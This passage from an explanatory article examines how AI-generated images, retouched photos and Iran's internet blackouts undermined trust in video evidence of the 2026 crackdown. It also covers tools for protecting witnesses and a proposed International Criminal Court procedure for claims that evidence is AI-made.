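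On 21 April, President Trump shared a post by Yakoby claiming that Iran was about to hang eight women. Iran's judiciary called the claim "fake news" and said that those still facing charges would at most go to prison. The women were real detainees, and a court had sentenced one of them, Bita Hemmati, to death. Someone had retouched their photographs, probably with AI, which made the women look artificial. On 22 April, Iran's embassy in South Africa posted openly AI-generated images of eight women, with a caption asking Trump to save them too and thanking ChatGPT. The joke shifted attention from Hemmati's death sentence to whether the women looked real.

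Alimardani also quotes a reply to authentic footage of Iranian casualties that Yakoby shared on 7 April. The commenter said that AI and manipulated headlines had "made me question everything" and that American taxpayers should stay out of the Middle East. This looks like the judgement avoidance that researchers found among critics of the Russian government, but it is only one comment, and the commenter may have opposed foreign involvement anyway.

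### What the blackout did and what AI did

The effects of the blackout and AI are hard to separate because the two often came together. A brief exception was 13 June 2025, when the bombing had begun but people could still get online. Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking group, expected the usual flood of old pictures with false captions but found genuine, often graphic footage from people in Tehran and, as it wrote for EDMO, "no vacuum to fill".

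In January, by contrast, NewsGuard had identified seven AI-generated protest videos within six days of the shutdown, with about 3.5 million views between them (Chopra, 2026, *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction*). Both supporters and opponents of the government had made them. A NewsGuard analyst told AFP that there was plenty of news but no way to get it, and that foreign users were filling the gap with AI. The comparison is rough because AI video had also improved in the seven months between the two events.

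A blackout can make video much weaker evidence. In the model of the shooting video, when fakes were rare, a genuine video had a 0.5 chance of coming out, and seeing a video multiplied the odds of a shooting by 50. If a blackout lowers the chance of a genuine video to 0.05 but leaves the chance of a fake unchanged, because the forgers live abroad, seeing a video multiplies the odds by only 5. That is the same drop as when AI made fakes ten times as common.

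During a blackout, the absence of video is also weaker evidence that no shooting happened. When the internet works, a viewer who thinks a shooting 20% likely and then sees no video of it should lower her estimate to about 11%, since someone would probably have filmed it. During the blackout, her estimate would fall only to 19%. Disconnecting citizens therefore somewhat harms a government that has killed nobody, but greatly helps one that has carried out a massacre.

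The blackout also did harm that AI could not have done, leaving people like the man in Sattar Khan dependent on state news and keeping witnesses from sending footage. Iran cut the internet for almost a week in 2019 during a crackdown that may have killed 1,500 people, long before convincing AI video existed. AI also isn't the most common source of false pictures. In the first two weeks of the 2026 war, Full Fact's *AI images, old videos and false viral claims* (2026) counted at least 15 real videos with false captions and eight AI-generated images among the posts it had checked.

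Most of the arguments about AI took place on platforms that few people in Iran could reach. In March internet connections were at about 1% of their usual level, and a government spokesperson said access would go to "those who can carry our voice further". So the disputes over the morgue, the graves and the bloody street probably affected Iranians abroad and foreigners more than people in Iran, many of whom knew someone who had died. Foreign opinion still matters to a government facing sanctions, air strikes and possible prosecutions.

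### Recording without getting caught

Alimardani and Rigot prefer protecting witnesses and their evidence from the start to responding to fakes one by one. They recommend phone apps such as ProofMode and Tella, which let people record and encrypt evidence and control the identifying data attached to it. Encryption could help someone at a checkpoint, because a guard scrolling through the phone's photos wouldn't find the footage, though a guard who noticed the app might ask why it was there.

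Signed provenance data helps later, when someone claims the footage is fake. Software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a secret digital key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file has not changed since it was signed. The most widely discussed standard for this is C2PA, which can also record later edits. If the original screenshot of the man on the Tehran street had carried such a record, and the editing software had added to it, viewers could have seen at what point AI was used.

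*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* points out that valid provenance data doesn't make the signer trustworthy or show that an event happened as the file depicts it. A state broadcaster, for example, could sign a staged video. Platforms also often strip the data when people upload a file, and someone who films a screen creates a new file without it.

Provenance data can endanger a witness in Iran. Police could use a signature tied to a person's name to identify whom to arrest, and an exact time and location could be almost as dangerous. Alimardani and Gregory therefore want provenance tools to record how someone made a video, including any use of AI, but not who made it. China's labelling system instead makes content traceable to a person through verified users and company logs.

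Removing this data doesn't always protect the person filming. On 1 June 2026, the man who filmed the protester facing the motorcycles announced that he was going to prison the next day, according to *Iranian Man 'Going To Prison' For Filming Tehran's Tiananmen Moment*. His camera angle would have shown roughly which building he was in, even without the data. The details France 24 used to place a photograph at Kahrizak can also help the police find the photographer.

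Evidence must still get out of the country. During the January blackout, people sent much of it through Starlink satellite equipment, which is expensive and illegal in Iran. Alimardani and Rigot suggest messaging apps such as Briar, which can pass files directly between nearby phones, and archives with copies in several places. Alimardani is also campaigning for satellite companies to connect ordinary phones directly to satellites during such crises.

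HRANA has compiled a 1,350-page record of the January crackdown that lists victims by name and doesn't depend on video. Calling a morgue video AI-made casts doubt on one file, but this record is harder to dismiss because thousands of victims have relatives, neighbours and colleagues who know they are gone. Families in Venezuela disproved their government's claim about the boat strike in much the same way.

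Such a record takes months to compile and will always be incomplete. Alimardani knows of families who were too frightened to let anyone write down their children's names. Propagandists also add up HRANA's verified and pending cases, point out that the total falls short of the higher estimate of 30,000, and conclude that every figure is a lie. HRANA can answer this only by being open about what it hasn't yet confirmed.

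### Synthetic doubt in court

Evidence of this kind may eventually reach a court, where the accused can call it AI-made. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, a 2026 article from the University of Tehran, considers how the International Criminal Court should respond. It uses "synthetic doubt" for any objection that digital evidence may be AI-generated or altered. Such an objection takes almost no effort to make, but answering it can require original files, platform records, laboratory work and expert witnesses. Raising one can therefore delay a trial or lead judges to give a genuine video less weight.

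The article proposes a procedure in three stages. First, whoever offers the evidence explains where it came from and how they preserved it, in more detail if the case depends heavily on it. The other side must then give a concrete reason for doubt, such as an inconsistent date or a visible flaw, and can't simply say that deepfakes exist. The judges order a closer review only after that, which might mean disclosing files, hearing an expert or looking for other evidence. They can exclude the evidence, but should rarely do so.

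The article argues that requiring a defendant to give a reason for his doubt wouldn't violate the court's statute, which forbids shifting the burden of proof onto him. The court already requires defendants to give notice if they plan to rely on an alibi, and this doesn't oblige them to prove their innocence. Judges should also ask less of a defendant who can't see the original file because the prosecution has it.

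Under these rules, a commander on trial for the January killings couldn't discredit the Kahrizak videos by pointing to Yakoby's picture, since that picture came from somewhere else. He could object to the sharpened picture of the man on the Tehran street, because two officers had visibly merged into one in it. The prosecution could then produce the original video, and the objection would do little harm to its case.

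Footage from frightened witnesses would be harder to defend. The article says that missing provenance data should normally count neither for nor against a video, particularly one from a war zone. But it also lists missing originals and unexplained compression as possible reasons for a closer review. A protester who sends a video through a messaging app and then deletes it from her phone before a checkpoint creates both problems. The article advises investigators to save and hash the best available copy as early as possible, and to record how they obtained it in a form they can disclose without exposing her.

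No chamber of the court had ruled on a fully developed objection of this kind when the article appeared. Neither Iran nor the United States has joined the court, so it may never hear a case about the January killings or the school in Minab.
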